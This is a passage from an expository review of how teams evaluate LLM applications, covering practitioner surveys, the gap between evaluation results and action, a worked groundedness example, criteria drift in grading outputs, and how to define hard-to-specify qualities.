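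In the earlier Microsoft study, Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people and then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees who had contributed to code repositories containing LLM code. Only 332 responded (under 3%), and 182 of them went on to the questions about LLMs. Of the respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, and 36.3% reported that proper evaluation mechanisms were lacking. About half (50.6%) had tried automated judges, and nearly all of those found them at least somewhat useful, yet 65.6% of respondents reported that evaluations by LLMs were unreliable. Van der Maden and colleagues misquote two of these figures, writing that teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

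The investment firm Amplify Partners ran the largest survey from later in 2026, together with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Yaron (2026) presented the results in July in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*. Of 1,048 respondents, 61% used manual review or vibe checks, 45% used human preference feedback, 41% used automated judges and 27% had fixed test sets. LangChain, which sells tools for building and evaluating agents, received 1,340 responses to its *State of Agent Engineering* survey in late 2025.

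| Survey | When | Who answered | Human judgement | Automated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Published 2024 | Microsoft employees | 76.6% reported manual effort | 50.6% had tried them |
| Pan and colleagues | July to October 2025 | 31 people with a deployed agent | 74% | 52% |
| LangChain | November to December 2025 | 1,340 people, 63% of them in technology | 59.8% | 53.3% |
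| Yaron | Presented July 2026 | 1,048 people, about 68% at organisations with fewer than 100 people | 61% | 41% |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, so the apparent fall in the use of automated judges after two steady years may not be real. The Microsoft figure includes people who had tried a judge and stopped. LangChain seems to count only organisations that run evaluations, and 29.5% of its respondents did not. If so, about 38% of all the organisations in its survey used judges (0.533 × 0.705), and the apparent fall to 41% becomes a small rise. Even that comparison would mean little, because LangChain's survey and Yaron's reached different people. Founders and chief technology officers were the largest group in Yaron's, and a start-up founder has different reasons for choosing a method than an engineer at Microsoft does.

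The wording of the answer options also affects survey results. In Yaron's survey, 11% of respondents said they had no formal evaluation process. In a 2025–2026 survey by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, 31% said they did not evaluate at all. Someone who tries a few prompts before each release could choose "manual review / vibe checks" in the first survey and "don't evaluate" in the second.

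Yaron's survey is annual, so its results are the closest available evidence of a trend. In her talk, she said that informal review was the most common method "as always", and that evaluation was again the most frequently named challenge, though its lead was shrinking. Evaluation was at 20% this time, against 18% for orchestration (coordinating models, tools and steps). A new group of volunteers answers each year, so the rankings are more informative than a change of a few percentage points. Human judgement also ranks first in all four surveys in the table, which is harder to attribute to the choice of sample.

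All of these figures are self-reported. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the code, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects. The projects' quality assurance consisted mostly of testing basic functions and restricting risky actions. They rarely tested hostile inputs or failures that develop over several steps, such as an agent that misreads a web page and then deletes the wrong file. Companies may have better private tests, and repositories don't record developers' informal checks. Still, a team can truthfully report running automated tests even if those tests miss the most important failures.

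### Should teams outgrow informal checks?

One view is that teams use informal checks until they have something better. Nahar and colleagues describe manual testing as a laborious problem that needs solutions. Anthropic added automated tests to its coding agent Claude Code only later in development. The tests first covered narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then harder ones such as over-engineering. Anthropic's guide recommends writing tests early because this forces a team to specify what success means.

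The main argument for moving on from informal checks is that they are poor at detecting change. If a fault occurs in 5% of conversations, a developer who tries ten has a 40% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.95^10). If an update doubles the fault rate to 10%, there is still a 35% chance that ten more conversations will contain no fault. The developer will probably also try different prompts on each version and judge the responses by a slightly different standard.

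Van der Maden and colleagues argue instead that informal checks may be a necessary adaptation to LLMs, because the models are general-purpose, their outputs vary from run to run, and there is often no reference answer to compare those outputs with. People can notice that a story is dull or a reply is condescending before anyone has a metric for it. One interviewee called such checks "irreplaceable".

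People may keep using informal checks because they lack time, tools or training, so their continued use does not settle the matter. Several interviewees were unhappy with their own methods, and one called them "not at all scientific". Van der Maden and colleagues also acknowledge that their academic backgrounds influence which difficulties they see as fundamental and which as temporary. Their field, human-computer interaction, has long relied on observation and interpretation.

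*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that informal checks detect something real. It surveyed 51 individual users, most of them technical, and found that 82% tested models informally and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. It also analysed 40 public comparisons of models. In both the survey and the comparisons, people chose prompts from their own work and judged the answers by their own priorities.

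Itzhak and colleagues then imitated this process with LLMs. They wrote profiles of imaginary users, had an LLM rewrite coding problems as each user might ask them, and had LLM judges choose between two models' answers from that user's point of view. When they compared GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner, one model won 97% of the comparisons on the original benchmark problems, but the other won 77% on the problems rewritten for the beginner. Rewording the problems without personalising them hardly changed the result, so different wording alone doesn't explain the reversal.

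No beginner took part, and the LLM judges may have exaggerated what a beginner would care about. But if preferences depend this much on who is asking, developers who test a product with their own prompts may be choosing what suits developers. Informal checks are most useful for finding faults nobody has thought of, and they work better when the testers resemble the users. A case that reproduces each fault they find belongs in the regression set.

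### The results-actionability gap

Seventeen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described having evaluation results but not knowing what to change in response, which the paper calls the results-actionability gap. The next most common difficulties, defining what to measure and choosing a method, each affected 13.

Sometimes the feedback is too vague to act on. A researcher on a very small team recalled giving a training-support chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it "really patronizing". The developers had not seen it that way, but they accepted that they needed to do something. They could not tell from the complaint whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, reply length or the order in which it raised topics. Asking her to mark the sentences that annoyed her would have narrowed this down.

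A precise score can be just as unhelpful when the product has many interacting components. The designer of municipal services described getting 4.6 out of ten without knowing why. A low score could come from the prompt, the model, its randomness setting, the search step, or how the documents were divided into passages. The data scientist who had shown colleagues a flawed prototype said the cause might be "the combination of these six things", and finding it could require a new set of tests.

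Other teams never agreed on what a low score should lead to. A researcher at a company that makes case-management software held a meeting about evaluation and found that the designers, product managers and engineers had been talking about different things. They settled on measuring groundedness, which is how far the customer's documents support the product's answers. Product managers could understand it, and it was the option that colleagues "were rejecting the least". When she later asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product. Diagnosing the cause of a low score would not have solved this problem, because her colleagues had never agreed that the result should affect any decision.

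Findings can also arrive too late. The same data scientist reported problems near the end of development and was told, "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." After release, he said, nobody invested in fixing them. An early evaluation may not influence the product either, if its purpose is to win support. A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that at the start of a project, evaluations with users matter only if they help secure funding.

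The figure of 17 therefore includes at least two kinds of problem. People are unsure what to fix when feedback is vague or components are hard to separate, and they can't get a fix made when agreements are missing or findings arrive late. Better diagnostic tools would mainly help with the first kind.

Teams that do respond to evaluation results usually start with the prompt. Amplify Partners' *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), which covers the same survey as Yaron's talk, found that most respondents changed their systems' behaviour by updating prompts. Editing a prompt is a reasonable first attempt because it is quick and easy, but it may improve the score without solving the users' problem, as the following example shows.

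### Tracing a groundedness score of 0.5

Suppose the company-policy assistant retrieves three passages from the policy documents for each question. On 100 test questions, an automated judge decides that the passages support only 50 of the answers, which gives a groundedness score of 0.5. The HR department has already written a correct answer to every question, so the team can also count how many of the assistant's answers are right.

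A developer first reads 20 of the failed answers alongside the passages to check that the judge marked them correctly. The judge counts an honest "I can't find this in the policy" as supported. The team also reruns the assistant unchanged to see how much the scores vary by chance. Then it tries one change at a time, going back to the original version after each. All the figures here are invented.

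| Version | Supported answers out of 100 | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 50 | 46 |
| Original, second run | 52 | 45 |
| Less randomness in the model | 51 | 47 |
| New prompt: use only the passages, or admit that they do not contain the answer | 70 | 46 |
| Original prompt, but a person picks the right passages | 76 | 74 |

Reducing the randomness changes the results no more than rerunning the original does. The new prompt raises groundedness by about 20 points but doesn't increase the number of correct answers. Mostly, the assistant now says it doesn't know where it used to make unsupported statements. That makes it safer, but employees still don't find out what they can claim.

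Giving the model the right passages improves both scores, so the search step is the main problem. Picking passages by hand is useful only for diagnosis, because nobody can do it for every employee's question. The team still has to improve the search, perhaps by retrieving more passages or dividing the documents differently, and then run the 100 questions again.

If the team had looked only at groundedness, the prompt would have seemed nearly as good as better search, and much less work. Groundedness can also hide a search fault completely. If someone asks about dinner in Lyon and the search returns the rules for domestic travel, an answer that follows those rules counts as grounded but may give the wrong amount.

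Testing one change at a time can miss a change that helps only in combination with another. When the team combines the new prompt with the hand-picked passages, 94 answers are supported and 87 are correct. The prompt added no correct answers on its own, but with those passages it adds 13, because it stops the model from mixing the company's rules with what it has learned about expenses elsewhere. A team that undid every change that didn't produce more correct answers would have discarded the new prompt.

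Testing every combination avoids that mistake, but the number of versions grows quickly. With six components and two settings for each, changing one at a time takes seven versions, including the original, while testing every combination takes 64 (2^6). A reasonable compromise is to test changes separately first, then combine the ones that changed either score.

The company can't determine from any of these runs whether a groundedness score of 0.5 is bad enough to delay the release. It could have decided before the first run what would justify a delay, for instance by requiring at least 90 supported and 80 correct answers and naming the person who can keep the assistant in testing until it meets those minimums.

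### Three remedies that nobody has tested

To close the gap, Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning evaluation from the start of a project, keeping a running record of what the team learns, and making one change at a time. They based these recommendations on the interviews and earlier research, and did not test them with any team.

They describe the recommendations as based on successful teams, but 17 of the 19 interviewees reported the gap, including some whose methods serve as models. For planning ahead, one model is the data scientist whose colleagues released a product with known problems. His method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts with a list of things that must not happen, turns them into requirements, and links every test to a requirement. Another is the health-care engineer, who said that teams should have their evaluation tools ready before they start building,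 but whose own team's evaluation was not yet formalised. A researcher on an educational platform is a model for keeping records, but he also appears as a warning under the third remedy because his team often started again when it couldn't isolate a fault. The remedies may have reduced these people's problems, but they did not eliminate them.

Planning ahead is the most promising answer to findings that arrive too late. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that a team write down the most likely failure for each component, how to detect it, and what to adjust if it happens. For example, the policy assistant's search step might retrieve a passage from the wrong policy. The team could test for this with questions whose correct passages are known, and adjust the number of passages retrieved if the test fails. Such a plan would have shortened the diagnosis considerably, but it would not have helped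 the researcher with the groundedness score, because it doesn't specify who can stop a release.

Nahar and colleagues report that every team at Microsoft must get approval from a Deployment Safety Board before releasing an LLM feature, and again after a significant change such as moving to a new model. A bad result can therefore have consequences even when they are inconvenient for the team. The reviews lengthen the release cycle. The board mainly confirms that teams have followed the company's responsible-AI checks, so a harmless but unhelpful feature might still pass.

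Keeping records could make vague feedback more useful, particularly if experts explain why an answer fails as well as marking it wrong. Van der Maden and colleagues say one team saved weeks this way. They also predict that a team's tenth LLM project will take a fraction of the evaluation effort of its first, but they have no measurements to support this. Documentation was the least common of the ten practices, and one of the six people who did it said others were "not used to documenting things". A short log is probably more realistic than a full account. Each change would get one line with the date, the effect on the scores, and whether the team kept it. In the policy example, the log should also include discarded changes, because the prompt that seemed useless in one run was valuable in another.

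Researchers could test the diagnostic advice with a fairly simple experiment. They could give comparable teams the same product with a planted fault, such as a search step that drops the last paragraph of every document, and measure how long each team takes to find it with or without a change log. The organisational problems would be harder to study because a planted fault can't recreate the pressure of a launch date or a manager's promise to a customer. Researchers would have to follow real projects and record which evaluation results led to a change, which did not, and who made the decision.

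## Why do criteria change once people read outputs?

A team that plans its evaluation before building a product has to describe a good answer before it has seen many, so some of its criteria are likely to change once grading starts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for this change and described the problem as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. The evidence came from nine people, who each used a prototype tool for up to 40 minutes.

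### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

All nine participants had built LLM systems for a company or product. They had answered a Twitter post seeking people interested in "who validates the validators", so they probably cared more about evaluation than most developers do. The researchers gave them a finished prompt for extracting up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describing each one in a sentence, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model. The prompt excluded hashtags and anything that a source like Wikipedia would not contain. Participants then used the tool, EvalGen, to build automatic checks for the outputs, thinking aloud as they worked. Three edited the prompt first.

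EvalGen works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria. The user can edit, delete or add to them, and choose whether code or an automated judge will check each one. Users can also write their own criteria, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
2. GPT-4 writes candidate checks for each criterion, usually several. EvalGen runs them on all the outputs and throws out any that crash.
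3. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that are probably bad and outputs that are probably good, going by the results of the candidate checks.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate whose verdicts best match the user's grades.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades, and the user can then run them on all 100 outputs.

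Each grade applies to a whole output. This saves time, but EvalGen has to treat a thumbs-up as a pass on every criterion, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion it refers to. Three participants found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once and wanted to grade each one separately.

Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this useful. One discovered rules that were missing from the prompt. One of the seven who began with criteria later said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

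### New criteria and new readings of old ones

Eight participants were pleased with how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted, but five of them later changed their criteria. They wanted to add a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they had not expected, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Approving a list of criteria in the abstract is therefore weak evidence that people will keep it.

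Two of them, for example, had the criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they gave a thumbs-down to any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied across outputs, both wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns.

That change of one word can greatly change a pass rate. Suppose every output lists three entities, and each has a 90% chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. If all three must be proper nouns, 73% of outputs pass (0.9³). If at least two must be, 97% pass (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The pass rate would rise by 24 percentage points even though the outputs stayed the same.

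Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but they disagreed about what it meant. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant wanted Nike left out of the list, while another wanted it listed without the hash symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same code check, which failed any output containing the symbol. This suited the second participant but passed outputs that the first considered bad. More grading would not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check relied on the same reading of the criterion. A third participant noticed that some outputs kept the symbol and others dropped it, and began to reconsider the rule, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

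At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how closely the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants still being unsure of their criteria while they graded.

### Measuring how well checks match grades

The report card uses two measures. Coverage is the share of the outputs a person graded bad that at least one check fails. The false failure rate is the share of the outputs the person graded good that at least one check fails. EvalGen combines them into a single score, called alignment:

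alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

This is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a set of checks can't score well by failing everything. That would give a coverage of 1, a false failure rate of 1, and an alignment of 0. (In one place the paper describes alignment as the harmonic mean of coverage and the false failure rate itself, which would reward false alarms. The formula above, from the paper's appendix, reproduces the published figures.)

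Before the study with practitioners, the researchers used these measures to compare EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier method that produces criteria and checks without asking anyone. SPADE then selects the smallest set of checks that covers all its criteria and stays within a limit on false failures. The comparison used two tasks, extracting information from 84 doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details and writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs.

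| | Medical task, EvalGen | Medical task, SPADE | Product task, EvalGen | Product task, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

In the product task, the researchers had graded 49 descriptions bad and 51 good. EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the bad ones (0.73) and wrongly failed about 20 of the good ones (0.39). They passed the other 0.61 of the good ones, so their alignment is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or 66%. SPADE's checks raised about as many false alarms but caught only 24 bad descriptions. More than a third of the roughly 56 descriptions that EvalGen's checks failed were good.

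An alignment score is hard to interpret by itself because it doesn't correct for chance. A check that passed or failed each output by coin toss would have a coverage of 0.5 and a false failure rate of 0.5, which gives an alignment of 50%. Both methods scored lower than that on the medical task, even though their checks failed a third of the bad outputs and only a tenth of the good ones, which is clearly more informative than a coin toss. A team learns more by reading coverage and the false failure rate separately.

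The comparison suggests that letting people choose the criteria can produce fewer and better checks. To check that product descriptions were positive, SPADE wrote code that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used an automated judge. EvalGen also needed only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had the grades for every output. But the researchers who ran the test also defined EvalGen's criteria, and two of them graded the outputs, so EvalGen's checks were likely to match the grades. The two methods choose between candidate checks differently, which may account for some of the gain. Since the criteria stayed the same throughout, the comparison provides no evidence for or against drift.

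### Discovering, learning or lowering the standard

At least three things could make people change their criteria, and a team should respond to them differently.

Someone may already have a standard they haven't put into words. The participant who did not want Nike in the list might have given the same answer before seeing any outputs, if asked about that exact case. In such cases, the person revises the written rule to fit a judgement of particular outputs that has stayed the same.

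Grading may also teach people about the task. Suppose a participant notices that many tweets name a company only in a hashtag, so a strict ban on hashtags would lose much of the useful information. The participant could have learned this from reading the tweets alone, without the model's outputs.

People may also lower their standard because the model keeps failing to meet it. The move from "all" to "most" looks like an example, and Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour. But the two participants may instead have realised that their rule was stricter than the task required. The prompt asked for well-known entities, and some common nouns are well known and have their own Wikipedia pages.

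An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to read the tweets alone, the tweets with a weak model's outputs, or the tweets with a strong model's outputs. Before and after reading, everyone would write down their criteria and grade the same small set of outputs from several sources.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Written criteria change, but grades on the shared outputs hardly do | People put an existing standard into words |
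| Grades change in a similar way in all three groups | People learned about the task |
| Readers of the weak model's outputs become more lenient than readers of the strong model's | People adjusted their standard to the model |

Grading the shared outputs at the start could itself cause some drift in criteria, so half of each group should grade them only at the end. The study by Shankar and colleagues had no comparison groups. Most of its participants also worked on someone else's task, with criteria that GPT-4 had suggested, so they had more to learn than a team evaluating its own product would.

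When people change a criterion because they have discovered a standard or learned about the task, the new criterion is better and the team should adopt it. When they have lowered the standard, the team should keep the original criterion and report how often the product misses it, unless someone with the authority decides that a lower standard is enough. "Most" may be fine for tweets, but listing only most of a patient's allergies in a clinical summary is a serious failure, even if the model does it often.

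### Teachers and data labellers

Criteria changed in this way long before LLMs. University teachers usually publish their grading criteria before students start an essay. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that such lists can't cover everything that makes an essay good. A typical rubric has 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from published lists. Sometimes an essay's quality depends on something the rubric leaves out, which he calls an emergent criterion. The teacher then has to ignore it or break the promise to use only the published criteria. Sadler also argues that criteria get part of their meaning from students' work, and Shankar and colleagues later found something similar. He developed these points in conversations with academics and did not measure how often the problem occurs.

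Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, recorded 12 lecturers at two English universities thinking aloud while they each graded two assignments. Most judged the work as a whole and used written criteria afterwards, if at all, to check or justify a grade. Two-thirds compared assignments. After grading the second, one lecturer decided his mark for the first had been too low and changed the marks to widen the gap. Giving each lecturer two assignments may have encouraged such comparisons.

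One lecturer in the recordings both discovered a standard and lowered one. The lecturer had spent about an hour on each of several weak assignments, and "it wasn't until I got a good one that I realised" what was wrong with them. This is a reason to include some good outputs in any sample a team reads. The lecturer was also more forgiving about poor references to government documents because the whole class struggled with them. A developer who has read 50 outputs with the same fault may become similarly forgiving.

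Some grading software lets instructors change a rubric as they grade. *Gradescope* (2017) describes a system with a "dynamically evolving rubric" for each exam question, which instructors at 200 institutions had used to grade more than 10 million pages. When an instructor changes a deduction, the software applies the change to exams already graded, according to the University of Dayton's *Simplify with Gradescope*. Adding a deduction for a newly noticed mistake takes more work, because someone has to find which earlier exams contain it.

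People who label data to train machine-learning models have the same difficulty. A labeller sorting web pages by whether they are about travel might come across a page that sells suitcases and have to reconsider what counts as travel. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called such changes in a person's idea of a category concept evolution. Writing complete instructions beforehand seldom solves the problem because, as Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) note in *Revolt*, this is often prohibitive even for concepts that seem simple.

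Kulesza and colleagues addressed this by letting people sort items into named groups within each label. Someone labelling pictures of cats could put lions in a separate group, decide later whether they count as cats, and move the whole group at once. In their experiments, people who used groups labelled more consistently than people who had only the usual labels. A team grading LLM outputs could do the same by giving doubtful outputs a short tag, such as "company named only in a hashtag", and deciding how to grade each tagged group after seeing more cases.

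This older research makes it less likely that criteria drift is a by-product of EvalGen or of one weak model. It also shows that lowering the standard to suit a model can't fully explain the drift, because a person sorting web pages by topic has no model to accommodate.

### Do criteria settle with more time?

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have reached stable criteria if they had kept grading past forty minutes. They argue that criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, so a new model or an edited prompt can make the criteria change again. They compare graders to judges, whose understanding of a legal standard continues to develop as they hear new cases. This is an argument by analogy, since nobody in their study graded for long enough to test it.

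Research on concept evolution provides some evidence over a longer period. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels.

Some of those changes must have been slips. With two possible labels, slips should go in both directions about equally, for example 18 pages from yes to no and 19 from no to yes. A split of 30 to 7 would suggest that the person's idea of the category had become narrower or wider. In a statistical test, six of the nine experts had changes so lopsided that chance would rarely produce them. Four weeks were therefore not enough for most of these experts' ideas of the category to settle, even on a fixed set of pages.

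More recently, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found a lot of inconsistency but little sign that raters shifted in the same direction. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared in both rounds, but the raters weren't told this. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have really changed.

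Individual ratings were much less steady. The correlation between rounds was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. People gave qualities such as originality and clarity about the same importance each time. But they were rating a fixed list of eight qualities, so the study could not detect drift in which people add a criterion.

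Unstable ratings can also make it hard to tell whether tuning a system on them helped. In the study, the researchers adjusted an LLM evaluator to match the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared when the researchers corrected for the change in the repeated idea's rating. Since that change may have been zero, the correction could have removed a real gain. The safer conclusion is that a team should have people regrade some outputs a few weeks later, to learn how much their grades vary before interpreting any change as drift.

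People's standards can rise considerably over more than a year. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models they are. Voters choose the better answer, call a tie, or declare both bad. The analysis included only models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among voters the researchers could track for at least a month, it rose by 1.90 points a month.

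Harder questions don't seem to explain this. The rise was almost as large after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, although they could not read the prompts. People's preferences between models were steadier. In 2024, when voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

These voters became stricter, while the two practitioners who settled for "most" became more lenient. Both changes would make sense if people judge outputs partly by what they expect from models. Repeated faults from a weak model would then lower their standards, and better models would raise them. But Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters demanded more or had become better at spotting faults, which would be a form of learning. They also found that seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people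 harsher in the next, so if expectations are responsible, they appear to build up over many encounters.

The Arena votes also help answer the objection that the EvalGen study used an old model. Better models remove some of the faults that caused drift among EvalGen's participants, but Arena voters' standards kept changing even as models improved rapidly. Arena voters write their own prompts and have no rubric, so the monthly figures can't be assumed to hold for a product team. No study here tracked a product team's written criteria for months.

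### Using drift without being misled by it

Some tool designers treat drift as a source of good criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises earlier tools for requiring people to state all their criteria at the start. It presents Attune, a tool for building automated scoring systems, which derives criteria from examples instead. For scoring, Attune also looks for criteria that distinguish outputs with different scores, since a fault found at every score can't explain why one answer deserves a 4 and another a 2.

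Criteria written after reading outputs may fit the sample too closely. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria that experts, lay users and LLMs wrote before and after seeing outputs, and found that the later ones converged on features of those outputs. They warn that relying on LLMs alone to write criteria could fit the rubric to flawed responses. A serious fault that does not occur in the sample may also never get a criterion. Before reading any outputs, a team could write down the few things the product must never do. Doing this, and then reading outputs from more than one model, would reduce both risks.

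Drift also leaves a team with grades that follow different standards. In an invented example, someone grades 16 outputs, each listing three entities. Five of the first eight outputs have three proper nouns, two have two, and one has one. The last eight have the same mix. The grader requires all three entities to be proper nouns in the first eight outputs, but only most of them in the last eight. EvalGen has two candidate checks, one for each rule, and each applies its rule without error.

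| Grades | Alignment of the "all" check | Alignment of the "most" check |
|---|---|---|
| First eight under "all", last eight under "most" | 91% | 67% |
| All 16 regraded under "most" | 83% | 100% |

The mixed grades include four thumbs-down. The "all" check catches all four but wrongly fails two of the 12 good outputs. The "most" check wrongly fails none but catches only two of the four, because the other two were bad only under the old rule. EvalGen would therefore choose the "all" check, even though the person has abandoned that standard. If the person regraded the first eight outputs under the new rule, EvalGen would choose the "most" check instead.

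EvalGen let people go back and change their grades, and several participants were glad of this. But one of the two who had relaxed the proper-noun rule twice gave a thumbs-down to an output without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This kept the change of mind out of the tool's data and made the old standard look better supported than it was. *Machine Teaching* (2017) calls relabelling everything after each change "a huge burden", but a team can limit the work by noting which criterion each thumbs-down was for and regrading only the outputs that the new wording could affect.

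## How do teams decide what good means when it is hard to specify?

A team has to put a criterion into words before it can revise it, and for some qualities that is the hardest step. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the team behind Google's NotebookLM, which wanted to know whether the podcasts its product generates were entertaining and found that it could not learn this from yes-or-no ratings or rating scales. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked eight practitioners to write instructions for an automated judge that would choose between news headlines. One found it hard even "to figure out what it means for a title to be good".

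People often recognise a bad output before they can explain what is wrong with it. In *MetricMate*, by Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, six people wrote criteria for a hospital intake chatbot while looking through 50 of its replies. One objected to a reply containing "it sucks", but said only that the replies "should not be like that".

### Writing down likes and dislikes

A researcher on an educational platform told van der Maden and colleagues that he keeps a long list of "quality markers". When he likes or dislikes an output, he tries to work out why and adds the reason to the list. He then gives the list to an LLM as criteria. He finds the LLM most useful when it points to specific strong or weak passages instead of giving a score, and he makes the final decision himself.

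The designer of the creative-writing assistant graded characters' lines out of ten in a spreadsheet, without recording her reasons. Her marks showed which prompt worked best, but a colleague could not have repeated the grading from the marks alone. A column for reasons would have helped, because reasons can be turned into criteria. For instance, "A ten-year-old wouldn't say this" could become "each character's vocabulary fits their age".

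The first rewording of a criterion is often still too vague. Interviewees turned "useful" into "saves money or improves quality". A team can measure money saved, but "quality" needs further rewording. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest splitting friendliness into smaller statements, such as whether the chatbot uses greetings and whether its tone is friendly. Greetings are easy to check, but a friendly tone is almost as hard to define as friendliness. To decide when to stop rewording, a team can give the criterion to two people who have not discussed it and see whether they pass and fail the same outputs.

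A precise criterion can also be wrong for the product. One interviewee worked on filtering media content, where a list of blocked words is a simple test of whether text is appropriate. In a music catalogue, that list would block lyrics and an artist called Child Abuse.

### From "patronising" to a testable criterion

The following example is invented but starts from the complaint about the patronising training-support chatbot.

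Suppose the chatbot teaches staff to use new accounting software. A tester tells it she has reconciled accounts for six years but never used this program, and asks how to match one payment to two invoices. The developers ask her to mark the parts of the reply that annoyed her. She marks a reassurance that the task is less scary than it looks and a definition of an invoice.

The developers' first criterion is "the reply is respectful", but the reply was polite and would pass. Their next, "the reply contains no definitions", would fail replies whose definitions help beginners. They then write a criterion that relates the reply to the user's message: "The reply does not explain anything the user's message shows they already know, or reassure them about a worry they have not expressed."

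| Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't worry, this isn't as scary as it looks! An invoice is a bill that a customer has to pay. Open the payment, choose Split and tick both invoices." | Fail | She expressed no worry, and her experience shows that she knows what an invoice is |
| "Open the payment, choose Split and tick both invoices." | Pass | It answers the question and explains nothing she already knows |
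| "Open the payment, choose Split and tick both invoices. Splitting lets one payment settle several invoices." | Borderline | She knows that one payment can settle several invoices, but perhaps not that this program calls it splitting |

The team decides to pass the borderline reply because she said the program was new to her. It adds a sentence to the rubric allowing explanations of the program's own terms, and includes all three replies as examples for the automated judge.

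Applying this criterion requires reading both the user's message and the reply. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence in a study of ten instructors checking AI-written feedback on students' programming exercises. In about 70% of 178 decisions, the instructors worked with the student's code as well as the feedback. The same message could suit one student but not another.

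The criterion also applies to one reply at a time, so it can't show whether the chatbot talks down to some people more than others. The tester in the original interview was a young Black woman. To check for such a difference, the team could send the same questions in wording that suggests users of different ages and backgrounds, then compare how often the replies fail the criterion.

### Negotiating a shared meaning

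When several departments have a say, they may use the same word for different things. At one case-management software company, the designers, product managers and technical staff had been talking about the user's actual experience, while the AI engineers and the researcher who called the meeting had something else in mind. The researcher's colleagues had also told her that relevance was too hard to measure. The company settled on groundedness as the least objectionable option.

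The negotiation gave the departments one quality they could all discuss, and her team wrote "performance metrics cards" to standardise definitions across products. But choosing the option with the fewest objections favours qualities that are easy to understand and unlikely to embarrass anyone. Groundedness left out much of what the designers cared about, since a grounded answer can still be irrelevant. The team could have kept relevance on the card, marked as something it could not yet measure, so nobody would mistake a good groundedness score for a good user experience.

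Team members who agree that answers should be "grounded" can still interpret the word differently. If the company-policy assistant adds "ask your manager if you're unsure", and the policy never mentions managers, some people will call the answer grounded and others won't. To find such differences quickly, team members can each grade the same ten answers alone before the meeting, then discuss only the ones they disagree on.

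### Starting from what must not happen

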